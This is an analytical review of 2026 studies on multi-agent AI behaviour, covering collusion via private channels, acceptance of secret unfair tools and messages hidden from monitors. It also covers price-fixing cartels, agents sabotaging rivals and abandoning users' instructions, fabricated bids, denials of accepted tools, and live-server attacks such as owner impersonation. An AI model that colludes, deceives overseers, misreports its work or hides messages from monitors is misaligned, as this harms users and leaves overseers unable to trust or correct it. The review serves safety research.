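Agents that collude and agents that cooperate both agree on who will do what, so their messages can look alike. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also measure the results. In one simulated workplace, agents share out software tickets. Each has its own skills and free hours, so the same ticket can cost one agent far more effort than another. The group's score F rises with the number and priority of the tickets taken. It falls with the effort they cost, and with each ticket that more than one agent claims. If the agents make the choices x, and x* is the best set of choices open to them, the group's regret is

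regret = F(x*) − F(x)

A regret of zero means the group could not have done better. Incompetent agents also produce regret, so Nakamura and colleagues compare each group with an otherwise identical one that has only a public channel.

To find out who benefits, they also calculate each agent's regret, which is the most it could have gained by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the outsiders minus the average regret of the pair. If each member of the pair could have gained 1 more point and each outsider 4, the advantage is 3, meaning the pair came closer to its best options than the outsiders did.

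GPT-5.4 separately scores the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. Together, the two measures can distinguish agents that talk about colluding from agents that profit from it.

### Collusion without an instruction

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models, each in the same ten randomly generated situations, and recorded what changed when two of the agents gained a private channel:

| Change compared with a public channel only | Pair not told to collude | Pair told to maximise its joint reward |
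|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models (58%) | 15 of 19 models (79%) |
| Collusion score for messages rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models (11%) | 15 of 19 models (79%) |

The paper's abstract concludes that most models have a propensity to collude under this test, even unprompted. However, the 58% is the share of models, not runs, that showed any rise in advantage, however small. If the channel made no difference, about half the models would still show a rise. If each model were an independent coin toss, 11 or more of the 19 would show one about a third of the time. The result for prompted pairs is much harder to attribute to chance, since 15 or more models would show a rise only about 1% of the time.

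In an appendix, Nakamura and colleagues test the averages and conclude, more cautiously, that the private channel reliably leads to collusive communication but not to a reliable gain from the agents' actions. When agents were not told to collude, the channel raised the score for messages by 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no gain. They call planning without acting "collusion on paper".

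Some of that communication may be harmless. On the simplest of the judge's scales, 1 means very weak hints of collusion and 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so half a point is a small change. In the paper's example of an unprompted message, one agent claims a task that suits its skills, suggests that its partner take another, and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" A manager would welcome this division of work but might object to the agents arranging it in private.

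The private channel also gives the pair more opportunity to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this effect from the effect of secrecy. A comparison group with an extra channel that everyone could read would help separate the two.

The best evidence that unprompted agents act on their plans to collude comes from one small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and it is weak as an existence proof. When Nakamura and colleagues extended the model's test from ten situations to 50, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. They chose this model because its first results were high, which tends to exaggerate an effect, and they call the finding exploratory.

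Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, apparently lacked the skill to profit from collusion. Agents running on it planned to collude when told to but gained no significant advantage, even when they chose first and had better options available.

An agent's position in the group also affects how well collusion works. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. When instructed to sabotage the hospital at their own expense, the coalitions with the supplies agent raised its regret from 0.04–0.09 to 0.16–0.30, on a scale where 1 is the worst outcome.

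### Accepting a secret tool

Zeng and Rudzicz use two four-player games to study whether an agent will accept a tool for colluding when it is free to decline. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and may lie about them, and the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing unless somebody cleans the river, and can freeze one another for a few turns. The researchers offer one agent either a private channel or secret strategic hints. If it accepts, it names a partner, and the tool works only if the partner also agrees.

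The basic offer states openly that the tool is secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the four smallest accepted all 4,000 offers. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every one. The rates for the private channel show how much depended on the conditions:

| Model | Accepted openly unfair offer | Partner also agreed | Accepted without instructions to maximise points | Accepted neutral wording | Accepted when the offer raised ethical concerns | Accepted a fair tool open to everyone |
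|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% to 95% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 58% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 23% | 68% | 100% | 3% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The fair tools are an important control. The ten models that accepted the unfair tools accepted the fair ones almost as consistently, so they may have accepted whatever the game offered. Only Qwen2.5-72B distinguished between the two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused both, so its refusal of the unfair tools does not show that it was judging fairness.

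Both of these models changed their answer when Zeng and Rudzicz described the same secret tools neutrally, without calling them unfair or mentioning fighting other players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the hints 90% of the time. To check whether neutral wording makes models accept anything, Zeng and Rudzicz used it to offer two harmless tools to eight of the models. Six accepted both every time, Qwen2.5-72B refused both, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only one of the two, and that one 37% of the time. Neutral wording therefore did not make those two models, at least, accept whatever they were offered.

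Two other versions of the offer each left out one element. Removing the statement that the game's designer had provided the tool made little difference to most models, but it cut acceptance of the channel from 100% to 52% for GPT-4.1 and to zero for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the word "unfair" also changed little for most models, but Qwen2.5-72B went from refusing the hints to accepting them 86% of the time.

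Raising ethical concerns had a much larger effect, reducing acceptance to between 0% and 16% among the eight larger models, but three of the four small models still accepted at least 55% of the time. A sixth version, which added possible penalties, reduced acceptance among those three to between 33% and 65%.

Some models accepted the secret hints far less often without the instruction to maximise points and survival. Acceptance fell from 100% to 14% for GPT-4.1 and to 24% for DeepSeek-R1. Repeating the offer ten times with increasingly strong ethical arguments reduced GPT-4.1's acceptance to 40%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 still accepted every time. GPT-4.1 acknowledged the unfairness in 36 of 40 explanations for accepting.

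Each of these figures is the rate at which agents accept an offer once they receive it in one particular wording. Zeng and Rudzicz argue that an attacker would have no reason to attach a warning, which makes the acceptance rate under neutral wording more relevant to deliberate attacks. Their games cannot measure how often real agents receive such offers.

Newer models vary just as much. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the openly unfair channel 6% of the time and GPT-5.5 10%, while Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted it and Claude Opus 5 always did. All four always accepted it when the description was neutral. But Sonnet 5 refused even the neutral version when the offer mentioned an outside evaluator, whether or not the evaluator could inspect its decision. A test that mentions an evaluator could therefore record a rate of zero for a model that otherwise always accepts the neutral version.

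Opus 5's acceptance of the unfair channel fell to 20% when the offer stated that an evaluator could inspect the decision. That figure comes from 50 trials, ten for each of five wordings. The reported spread is possible only if Opus 5 always accepted under one wording and never under the other four, so the 50 trials are effectively five observations.

### From acceptance to use

Accepting a tool is one link in a chain. The chance that collusion occurs through a tool of this kind is

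P(offer) × P(accept | offer) × P(partner agrees | accept) × P(use | both agree)

For GPT-4.1 and the private channel, the second factor is 100% and the third is 30%. The third is lower because GPT-4.1 often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and Claude always refused. With the secret hints, only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. Zeng and Rudzicz measured the last factor only for the four smallest models, so it is unknown how GPT-4.1 or any newer model would use the tools.

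The small models used the tools. In Liar's Bar, Zeng and Rudzicz ran three series of 50 games and introduced the tools at game 20. With a private channel, the two allies' challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score per game rose from 10 to 32. With secret hints, the challenge rate fell from 85% to 50%. The rate stayed at 96% in series without a tool. The researchers also searched 1,869 private messages from 31 games for set phrases. By this measure, 80% of the messages revealed the sender's cards and 74% promised not to challenge the partner. Both kinds appeared in every game.

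These rates are based on narrow evidence. The allies in Liar's Bar were always the same two models, and each condition has only three independent observations because games within a series share a history. Thirty-one is also the exact number of games in one series after the tool is introduced.

The secret hints told both allies never to challenge each other. Zeng and Rudzicz write that agents with the private channel came up with this promise themselves, but their invitation may have suggested it. The invitation to join the hint alliance asks for the same commitment, and the invitation to the private channel follows the same template. If the channel invitation also included that request, challenges fell partly because the agents were following instructions, and the result supports only the claim that agents collude when told to.

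The results also only partly fit the paper's own definition of collusion, which comes from Foxabbott and colleagues and requires every colluder to gain and every victim to lose. In Liar's Bar, the allies gained, but the other players' average barely changed, from 2.99 to 3.06. Zeng and Rudzicz count the other players as losers because players in the series without a tool averaged 3.89, but that gap already existed before the channel opened. In Cleanup, the outsiders' average fell from 5.54 to 0.32 after the channel opened, but the allies' average also fell, from 6.79 to 5.87. The private channel clearly changed what happened in both games, but neither game clearly meets both conditions.

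### Messages that nobody can detect

Researchers could see the collusion in all these experiments. Motwani and colleagues point out that agents could in principle hide messages in text that is statistically indistinguishable from innocent text. If so, a monitor's failure to find covert messages would not show how common they are.

A short calculation shows why. Let π be the share of conversations that contain covert collusion. Let d be the share of those that the monitor flags, and f the share of innocent conversations that it flags by mistake. Then

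share flagged = πd + (1 − π)f

Suppose f is 0.1%. If the monitor catches half of all collusion, it will flag about 60 conversations in 10,000 when 1% are collusive, and 10 when none are. If the messages are perfectly hidden, the monitor flags collusive conversations as often as innocent ones, so d equals f and π drops out of the formula. The monitor then flags 10 conversations in 10,000, regardless of how many are collusive.

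A sceptic can object that the claim is very hard to test, because no message record could count against it if records look the same with and without collusion. The objection is sound when somebody asserts that hidden collusion is common, since the possibility of an undetectable message is no evidence that anyone sent one. But when hiding is perfect, a clean record is not evidence that collusion is rare either.

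How much this matters depends on whether agents can hide messages that well. To hide messages perfectly, agents must share a secret that the monitor lacks and have certain skills. Researchers can test those skills directly, but results from 2024 are a poor guide to current models. Less careful agents can be caught. When Nakamura and colleagues had a language model read the private channel and report collusion publicly, the coalition advantage of pairs told to collude fell from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 paired runs.

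Researchers can also test for the effects of a covert message without recognising the message itself. Dineen and colleagues check whether the receiving agent identifies the confidential fact more often than chance, and whether it still does so when a standard message replaces the real one. Similarly, researchers can use coalition advantage to detect that a pair of agents profits, however the two communicate. These tests could therefore disprove a claim that agents gain from covert messages or learn things they should not know.

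These tests are easier in a laboratory, where Dineen and colleagues knew the secret and Nakamura and colleagues knew which agents formed the pair. An auditor of the fifty insurance agents imagined earlier would have to check 1,225 pairs. With a false alarm rate of 1% per pair, about 12 pairs would look suspicious even if every agent were honest. Some effects may also appear outside the system the auditor can see, such as when somebody uses a leaked secret months later.

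Asking the agents is no substitute for checking system records. Zeng and Rudzicz asked the four newer models about cases in which they had accepted a neutrally described secret tool. The models denied accepting it in 2 of 228 answers when the observer could check the record, and in 70 of 228 when the observer could see only the agent's public report. Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for 48 of those 70 denials and Opus 5 for none. Zeng and Rudzicz recommend relying on system records. If operators kept such records across real deployments, they could at least count the agents that had a private channel, even without knowing what passed through it.

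## How outcome rates change with the model, the group and the rules

Many of the rates in the collusion experiments come from a few independent runs. Other experiments from 2026 used hundreds or thousands of runs, so chance has little effect on their rates. Those rates still differed by tens of percentage points when researchers changed the model, the number of agents or a single rule.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

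Anthropic's August 2026 article describing its pricing game also reports an experiment in which agents received orders that they could not all carry out. Three copies of one Claude model each had their own virtual machine and access to a fourth, which hosted a Python program. Each copy was told to rewrite the program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

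With every model, the agents quickly came to treat obstruction by the others as deliberate and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that found and killed rival processes in a loop, and disguised their code as another agent's. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs never settled.

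With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly settled within two hours.

With 120 runs, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 is about 94% to 99.5%. That interval applies only to three copies of the model, each able to lock the others out of one server.

The 98% also depends on classifying each run by how it ended. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce, so counting every run that included a lockout would make them look more aggressive. A truce also did not always serve the users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest for the fastest language. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers then abandoned their own users' instructions.

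Anthropic writes that behaviour seen in real deployment inspired the scenario, but the article gives no rate for that behaviour.

The models differed even more in another of the article's experiments, which had 400 runs per model. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and could find the better one only by pooling facts that each agent held privately. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of every other model did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, whichever model it used.

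### Copies that make the same choice

When agents share a model and have similar instructions, they often make the same choice, even with countless options. In an early version of an experiment in which 30 agents built a computer game, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". Two of the 30 agents picked at random would have chosen the same name at least 35% of the time. When Anthropic asked another group to create something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program.

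The same rate per agent can produce different outcomes for a group, depending on how similarly the agents choose. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 1% chance of making a disastrous choice. If they choose independently, at least one will make that choice in about 26% of runs, and all 30 almost never will. If they always choose alike, all 30 will make it in 1% of runs, and none will in the rest.

The article includes such joint failures. Agents managing jobs on a system with limited capacity all tried to get their own jobs through by repeating their requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray, the agents all betrayed each other at the same moment.

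Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and presumably won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation. The 18 agents that chose the same name also all started at the same time, which is unusual outside a laboratory. The correlation in these experiments is therefore probably higher than in most real groups, but nobody has measured by how much.

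### Changing one rule

In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) used 33,924 games to test how a group's rules affect its safety. In each game, three agents hold 12 units of resources between them and have three rounds to contribute a required amount to a common fund. After each failed round before the last, a rule determines who, if anyone, is eliminated. If the fund is still short after the last round, all the remaining agents are eliminated. Elimination stands for consequences such as shutting an agent down or giving it less computing power.

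Chen used every way of dividing the 12 units in whole numbers, 19 in all, and combined each with 12 possible targets for the fund. That makes 228 contexts. Seven models played in all of them under five rules, each model only with copies of itself. The table gives the average share of agents eliminated:

| Model | Nobody eliminated before the end | Random agent | Agent chosen by vote | Poorest agent | Richest agent |
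|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 15% | 32% | 34% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 18% | 35% | 19% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

The average rate across the whole table is 26%, but only five of the 35 combinations are within five percentage points of it. The average is therefore usually a poor prediction of the rate for a particular model and rule.

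Changing the rule can affect different models in opposite directions, so a correction measured on one model cannot be relied on for another. Eliminating the richest agent instead of the poorest cut Gemini 3 Pro's losses from 48% to 9% but raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 19% to 42%.

Chen concludes that no rule is a safe default, but in these averages that conclusion depends on one model, Gemini 3 Pro. Eliminating nobody before the end was the safest rule for the other six models, and five of those had almost no losses under it. Gemini 3 Pro lost 41% of its agents under the same rule.

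Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 contexts. Because this result held across so many conditions, it is more likely to hold elsewhere than any percentage in the table, although all the contexts are versions of one simple game.

The averages also give equal weight to all 228 contexts, which Chen chose to cover every possibility rather than to match how often real groups face each one. For most of the models, losses were concentrated in games where the group had to contribute a large share of its resources. A deployment with mostly low contribution targets would therefore have lower rates than those in the table, even with the same model and rule.

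Removing a single sentence could change outcome rates as much as changing the model. Using GPT-5.1 and the rule that eliminates the poorest agent, Chen deleted the sentence that said the poorest agent would lose from 17 of the contexts. In one-round games, the share in which a poorest agent was eliminated fell from 81% to 22%. In three-round games, it fell only from 87% to 65%, because agents could work out the hidden rule after seeing the first elimination.

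Chen attributes the effect to the naming of a target. A simpler explanation is that the sentence told agents whom they could sacrifice, and without this information they could not target anyone. The behaviour partly returned in longer games, which fits this explanation well.

### Group size

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents from two to many thousands. In their game, two randomly chosen agents meet and each picks one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. In almost every case the group eventually agrees on one word, though nobody asks it to.

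Running thousands of language models at once would have been too expensive, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to pick each word given each possible memory, then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. This allowed 100,000 runs at a single group size, which reduces sampling error to a fraction of a percentage point.

Groups of three GPT-4o agents choosing between the words "White" and "African" settled on "African" 60% of the time. This rose to 72% for groups of ten, 98% for groups of 100 and 100% for groups of 1,000. More trials with groups of three would have made the 60% estimate more precise, but would not have shown that groups of 1,000 always chose "African".

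Group size can reverse the outcome. A single agent running on Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so no standard test size would be large enough for every case.

To explain why large groups become predictable, Flint and colleagues describe the group by the share of agents x_k that have each possible memory k. These shares change according to

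dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents that leave memory k after a meeting, and the double sum counts those that arrive. In a small group, a few lucky early matches can tip everyone towards either word. In a very large one, luck averages out and the equation determines the result. The team can therefore predict what happens in groups too large to simulate, which a table of measured rates alone would not allow.

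The equation applies to a two-word game in which all agents run on the same model and any two can meet. Flint and colleagues argue that researchers can no longer assume that group size doesn't matter for collusion or deception, but they did not test either. In the pricing games run by Keppo and colleagues, the price lift rose when a third seller joined and fell when a fourth did, so the effect of group size need not go in one direction.

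The effect of group size can depend on the model. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together, larger groups merged a smaller share of their code into the final product. The decline was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but newer models merged most of their code even in groups of 80.

### Zero violations in 384 episodes

In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) compared ways to stop an agent from sending a confidential file to another organisation. The agent plans the work and can choose a specialist inside or outside its own organisation. In some scenarios, keeping the work inside earns fewer points. The agent may send the file out only with approval or after an authorised removal of the sensitive parts. Under each set of safeguards, four models went through 96 scenarios, for a total of 384 episodes.

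Without any safeguard, agents broke the rule in 46 episodes. A detailed written rule reduced the number to zero. A software guard that checked the file's current label let 22 violations through, while one that checked the original restriction let none through.

The 22 violations are concentrated in a small part of the test:

| Episodes counted, with the guard that checks the current label | Violations | Rate |
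|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 22 of 384 | 5.7% |
| Scenarios where an ordinary edit could change the label | 22 of 96 | 23% |
| Those scenarios, DeepSeek V3.2 only | 18 of 24 | 75% |
| The same, where keeping the work inside paid less | 18 of 18 | 100% |

The overall 5.7% therefore combines episodes from a model that always broke the rule under certain conditions with many episodes in which no model broke it. The rate would have been higher if the test had included more scenarios with editable labels, and lower without DeepSeek. Abdullah X built the weakness into the guard to find out whether models would use it.

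The two zeros also have different causes. With the written rule, agents never tried to send the file out illegally. With the stronger guard, they tried in 51 episodes, and the software stopped them every time. A new model that followed written rules less reliably could raise the first rate without affecting the second, while a bug in the guard could raise only the second.

The zero and the 22 do not establish that written rules work better than software, because the agents also received different information. The written rule stated that relabelling a file does not lift the restriction, whereas the weaker guard's instructions stated that the guard checked the current label. Abdullah X accepts that the experiment compares whole packages of safeguards and cannot separate the effect of this information from that of the type of safeguard. Zero in 384 is also compatible with a true rate of up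 to about 1% under the same conditions.

Only the planning agent makes decisions in this experiment, because an episode ends when that agent hands the task to a capable specialist. The results therefore concern how one agent behaves within an organisation's rules, and are weak evidence about how groups behave. Abdullah X writes that "deployment failure rates require separate validation".

### Price-fixing in Vending-Bench Arena

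Changes to a model can make a rate out of date even if the test stays the same. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation from the AI testing company Andon Labs, several agents run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year and can message and trade with each other. The instructions for the Mythos Preview test threatened underperforming agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's role in a Claude system card.

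In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview did the same, and all three models lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. According to Anderson, Anthropic blamed these behaviours on training in business skills and in resistance to hostile agents. It left this training out of Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the behaviours then disappeared.

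Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports more mixed results. The testers no longer found the earlier kinds of lying or power-seeking. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors. In one run it agreed to a cartel and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed price.

Anthropic changed more than one thing between the two versions, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from leaving out that training. Opus 4.8 was also worse at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 and accepted prices roughly twice as high, so some of the decline in cartels could be due to less skill rather than less willingness.

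Another possible cause is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation. It sometimes took this as a reason to go ahead, and sometimes declined to collude because doing so might be punished in the simulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 also mentions concerning signs of evaluation awareness but describes their effect on behaviour as modest.

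Within two months, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return of the deceptive and power-seeking tactics. In an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that in Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if both models had the same underlying rate.

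The count also depends on what qualifies as a cartel. In one case, Fable 5 publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A tester who looked only for explicit agreements would record no collusion, although customers might pay just as much.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, calls the model the company's most aligned to date on an automated behavioural audit. Ten days later, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that the model had set a profit record in a new Vending-Bench run while making up bids from suppliers. Both results can be true, since a model that behaves well across an audit's situations can still behave badly when competing for profit. The contents page of the Opus 4.8 system card lists a section on Andon Labs' tests, but that of the Opus 5 card does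 not.

The Opus 5 card includes a rate from real use inside the company. Monitoring caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it covered. The rate was similar for Mythos 5. These rates are per output, though, and a long task can involve many outputs.

### How quickly a rate expires

From early February to late July 2026, Anthropic introduced at least six models that Andon Labs tested, or about one every five weeks. Academic publishing is much slower. A journal received Flint and colleagues' paper in November 2025, when GPT-4o, one of the models it covers, was already old, and published it in August 2026.

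Outcome rates don't move in a consistent direction as models get newer, so researchers can't extrapolate from older models. Newer Claude models were better at ending the conflict over programming languages, but cartels became less common with Opus 4.8 and more common again with Fable 5. In Chen's games, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost more agents than Claude 3.5 Haiku under four of the five rules and did equally well under the fifth. Under the rule that eliminated the poorest agent, losses rose from 19% with the older model to 46% with the newer one.

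An existence proof stays valid longer than a measured rate. Opus 4.6 formed a cartel under the Arena's conditions, which showed that a Claude model could do so, and the later low rate for Opus 4.8 did not change that. The older result would have been a better guide to what Fable 5 might do than the more recent rate.

Chen recommends repeating the tests whenever the model, the prompt, the agents' resources or the rules change, and expects the procedure, but not the numbers, to carry over to real deployments. Repeating the tests can be inexpensive for simple scenarios. The fees for all 5,280 episodes in Abdullah X's study came to about $3. Repeating Anthropic's four-hour conflicts 120 times would take 480 hours of running time for each new model, with three agents running throughout.

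## Agents observed on live servers and on a social network

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers put agents in a situation they had written, usually a game with a score. Two lines of work from 2026 did not use games. One group gave agents real email accounts and servers and tried to make them misbehave. Other researchers collected millions of posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

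### Six agents and twenty testers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents over two weeks in February 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's messages, files and tools and runs it continuously. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service where its owner, the testers and sometimes other agents could message it. The agents could run any command on their machines and edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions.

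The agents began by emailing members of the laboratory. The testers could then try whatever they liked, with no set list of tests. The team wrote up sixteen cases, grouped in a timeline as eight harmful ones, four about the community of agents and four in which agents defended themselves.

Most of the harmful cases concern one agent and the people around it. An agent called Jarvis refused to give a stranger its owner's Social Security number, but handed over the whole email containing it when the stranger asked for the email instead. Another agent, Ash, agreed to destroy an email containing a tester's secret. It had no tool for deleting a single message, so it wiped its own email set-up and reported success, although the message was still in the online mailbox. In the only harmful case that depends on agents talking to each other, a tester told Ash and an agent called Flux to keep replying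 to one another, and they did so for about an hour.

The clearest example of one agent endangering another is one of the community cases. A tester persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for the Discord server and keep a link to it in its memory. The tester could still edit the document, and added "holidays" that called for Ash to behave in particular ways. On one holiday, Ash emailed Flux to try to manipulate it into shutting down. Ash also shared the link with Jarvis without being told to, which gave the tester a way to influence a second agent.

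Five attempts to make agents misbehave failed. Agents refused to forge an email's sender, to tamper with stored emails and to spread malicious messages to other agents. Two agents, Doug and Mira, rejected an email claiming that somebody had stolen their owner's Discord account. They then checked the claim by asking that same account, so Shapira and colleagues consider this success fragile. In the fifth case, Doug warned Mira about a suspicious tester and Mira promised to refuse future requests of that kind, but the researchers found no record of the promise in Mira's memory files.

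### Existence without a rate

The eleven successful attempts out of sixteen can't be read as a failure rate of 69%, because Shapira and colleagues did not, as they acknowledge, document every failed attempt. They write that their goal was "not to statistically estimate failure rates" but to establish that critical vulnerabilities exist, and they argue that a single concrete counterexample is enough for that.

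Several researchers tried to impersonate Ash's owner and failed. When a tester took the owner's display name in a channel where Ash already distrusted them, Ash checked the permanent account number behind the name and refused to cooperate. The tester then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no access there to its earlier suspicions, so it accepted the tester as its owner and deleted its memory files on request. If the testers had given up sooner, Ash would have appeared able to resist impersonation.

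The constitution case comes closest to giving a rate, because Ash refused to follow the planted instructions about half the time. After each refusal, the tester reworded the instruction, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, until Ash complied. The success rate was about 50% per attempt but 100% per goal. Even if rewording made no difference and each attempt had an independent 50% chance, an attacker who tried five times would succeed 97% of the time. The rate per attacker matters more than the rate per message when strangers can contact an agent as often as they like.

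### What the live setting adds

A live setting can reveal dangerous conditions that nobody would have thought to simulate. The impersonation worked because Discord lets people change their display names and Ash's suspicion did not carry over between channels. The email case depended on the lack of a delete button.

The objection that an agent might behave differently if its actions had real effects does not apply to this study, because the agents' commands changed real servers. The owner had to reinstall Ash's email by hand, for example. Some of the attacks required no special access, since any Discord user can change a display name and open a private channel.

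However, the setup was not necessarily typical of live systems. Shapira and colleagues let untrusted people message the agents, against OpenClaw's security advice, and removed the default limits on what the agents could do. The testers were experts looking for failures, and people initiated most of the agents' actions. The study does not show how many OpenClaw owners take similar risks or how often they face a determined attacker.

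The researchers once misjudged who was prompting the agents even on their own servers. An owner saw two agents replying to each other, apparently without end, panicked and took one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. Researchers who study Moltbook face the same uncertainty about nearly every account.

After the email incident, Ash's owner told it to write about the previous day, and it published a long account on Moltbook. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. Someone who saw only the public record would have seen one agent proud of defying authority and another policing it. They would not have known that the tester had asked for the deletion and the owner had asked for the post.

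### Risky posts on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes in topic communities. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 active accounts between the launch and 6 October. With counts this large, chance has almost no effect on the rates.

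Three studies of the first weeks counted risky content. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for posts that might lead other agents to act. The security company 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, had a language model classify posts as benign, toxic, manipulative or malicious. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched posts and comments for patterns typical of seven kinds of attack.

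| Study | Items examined | Share counted | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts | 18.4% | Any word or phrase from a list that includes "do", "use", "should" and "how to" |
| 10a Labs, all harmful posts | 228,684 posts | 18.3% | Toxic, manipulative or malicious content |
| 10a Labs, malicious posts only | The same posts | 1.5% | Scams, theft of passwords, harmful commands and the like |
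| Zhang and colleagues | About 483,000 posts and comments | 3% to 4% | Text matching an attack pattern |

The two figures of about 18% don't corroborate each other because they measure different things. Manik and Wang could count a post that recommends a good book, while 10a Labs could count an insult that contains no instruction. Most of the posts that 10a Labs counted as harmful are manipulative, a class that includes flattery, appeals to fear and anti-human rhetoric, and the company warns that this class may include too many posts. The 1.5% figure is more reliable because a security expert reviewed the posts that the model had flagged as malicious. It is also the closest to measuring what most people would call risky instructions.

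Other agents seldom resisted attacks. Zhang and colleagues classed 7.5% of the responses to attacks as defensive and 4.9% as compliant, while 17% discussed the attack as a philosophical question and most of the rest were neutral. Manik and Wang found that posts with instruction words drew more warnings than other posts. Both studies classify what agents wrote in reply, so even the "compliant" replies do not establish that anyone was harmed. Manik and Wang note that they have no information on whether any agent carried out an instruction.

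### How much of the activity was exchange

Much of the apparent conversation on Moltbook involved little exchange. Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, compared about 50,000 comments with the posts they appeared under and with ten random posts. In 65% of cases, the comment shared no more vocabulary with its own post than with the random ones. Comparing meanings instead of words showed that only a minority of these comments were related to their own post. Of all 3.5 million comments in the dataset, only 5% replied to another comment.

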